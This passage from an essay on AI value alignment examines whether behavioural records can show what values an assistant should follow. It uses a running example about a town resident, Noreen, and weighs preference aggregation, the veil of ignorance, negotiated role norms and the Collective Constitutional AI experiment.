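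How much the source matters depends on what someone does with the result. A historian could reasonably use the company's records to describe what the town was like. But the company wants Noreen to accept the values it found as a reason for how its assistant treats her, and she has good reason to refuse because it spied on her. If the company repeated the study with volunteers and got the same answer, the designers could rely on the new study, though the original spying would still be wrong.

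Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed and revocable consent as a precondition for using value profiles, whether from questionnaires or from behaviour. If Noreen revokes her consent to a personal profile, the company can delete it. Revoking her consent to a pooled result achieves much less. The result barely depends on any one person, so the assistant would go on treating her as before. Individual consent can protect her records, but the town should decide whether its average governs the assistant at all.

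### Behaviour that the system helped to produce

Suppose that after two years of reminders, most people in the town answer messages in the evening, and the company cites this as proof that they value doing so. Systems can change the behaviour they learn from, so the company has to show that its evidence is independent of its own influence.

Without reminders, let the chance of seeing this habit be 80% in a town that supports the rule and 20% in a town that doesn't. Someone who began with even odds would then be 80% confident that the town supports it. With reminders, the habit is likely either way. If the chances are 90% and 75%, the same person should be only

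$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.75}\approx 55\%$$

confident. The habit has become more common, but it now says almost nothing about what people value.

Kim and colleagues identify another circular problem. Developers need ethical principles to judge whether their training data are suitable, so they can't get those principles from a system trained on the same data.

The company could reply that influences shape everyone's values. Noreen's parents and church shaped hers, and we don't dismiss her values for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks influence alone discredits a value. But other influences can be as troubling as software. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation. For example, a shift worker who has never had a free evening may not think of asking for one.

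The company's case is weaker because it produced the support it now cites. It could look for independent evidence by withholding reminders from a random selection of people, although their colleagues would still message them at night. It could also tell people how the habit began and ask whether they want to keep it. A yes would support the company's case better than two years of replies.

### Satisfying preferences

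These objections all assume some idea of what would make a set of values acceptable. One traditional answer is that a system should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Its best-known mathematical support is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences are coherent enough for a number $U_i(x)$ to represent how good outcome *x* is for person *i*, that people agree about how likely things are, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. If the system's own preferences are equally coherent, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

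$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but equal weights are meaningful only if one person's gain can be measured on the same scale as another's loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is generally possible, and they think that even a single person's options are sometimes impossible to compare.

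Behavioural records would matter most under this standard, as the main evidence of what people prefer. Gabriel explains that this is a drawback because people prefer some things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others live, so a system that counted every preference might restrict Noreen because her neighbours dislike gambling or churches. And people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Using their considered preferences instead would remove many mistakes, but well-informed people can still have malicious preferences.

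### Principles that people could endorse

Gabriel doubts that anyone will find a single true morality to build into machines. Even if someone did, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and whoever controlled the machines would be imposing it on everyone else. He looks for principles that people could accept as fair while keeping their different values.

One place to look for legitimate values is where moral traditions already overlap. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state. There is less agreement about AI. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles require, and few came from Africa or South and Central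 America.

Gabriel also considers the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. If Noreen didn't know whether she would be an office worker, a shift worker or the owner of a betting company, she couldn't favour her own side. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to keep some control over it. They might also insist that it benefit the worst off.

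Behind the veil, Noreen has to set aside her own values, which are what a value profile contains, so her records can't show which principles she would choose. They could show how principles work in practice, for example how much sleep shift workers lose because of reminders. Gabriel also wants people to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in use, and records could give an early warning if, say, half the town switched the assistant off.

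But nobody makes the agreement behind the veil. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can give Noreen an argument that a principle is fair, but it doesn't commit her to anything.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its job, which the people affected would negotiate. They point out that companies already train chatbots partly this way. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

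A general assistant would have to meet the standard of a good human assistant. It wouldn't assume it knew what Noreen wanted, or pretend that a hard choice had one best answer. It would let her values change without steering them, and would refuse to harm other people on her behalf. A bank's assistant might need different norms from a supermarket's, even if both held the same profile of her. Negotiating a short list of norms is also more practical than measuring and comparing everyone's preferences.

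Here an assistant could use records only to learn what Noreen probably wants, and the negotiated norms would determine what it may do about it. A norm for banks might let the assistant offer her a block on betting payments but not impose one.

The difficulty is that betting companies are stakeholders in the negotiation too, and they are richer and better organised than people trying to stop gambling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want fair conditions for bargaining, or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, and they acknowledge that this would require new political institutions as well as better software. Where people can't agree, the researchers suggest using the norms people *would* agree to, but Dworkin's objection applies again here.

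### Public deliberation

People could also work out the values together. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that such discussions should go beyond ranking risks to consider which abilities AI ought to cultivate in its users, and how communities with different ideas of a good life can themselves author the models that serve them.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers looked for statements with support in both.

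Their measure multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. The rule about evening messages would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a rule that half of each group supported would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Average support is 50% in both cases, but the less divisive rule scores higher.

The researchers then trained a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on principles the company wrote. The two sets overlapped by about half. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion.

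The experiment shows that principles from the public can produce a capable model. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because participants voted on short statements and couldn't reply to one another. The researchers also designed the process and turned the winning statements into training principles. Only Americans took part, although people in many countries use chatbots. Looking for consensus also leaves the hardest disagreements unsettled. For example, the researchers left out a statement that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because it divided the groups.

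Records can't replace anyone's vote in such a process, because they don't contain the reasons that people would give each other. They could provide facts that participants don't know, such as that bettors who expect to break even usually lose, and help organisers notice who is absent. If Noreen's town met to discuss a rule for betting offers, someone could report that people place most of their bets after eleven at night. Noreen could then explain, if she wanted to, what it is like to receive an offer at midnight.
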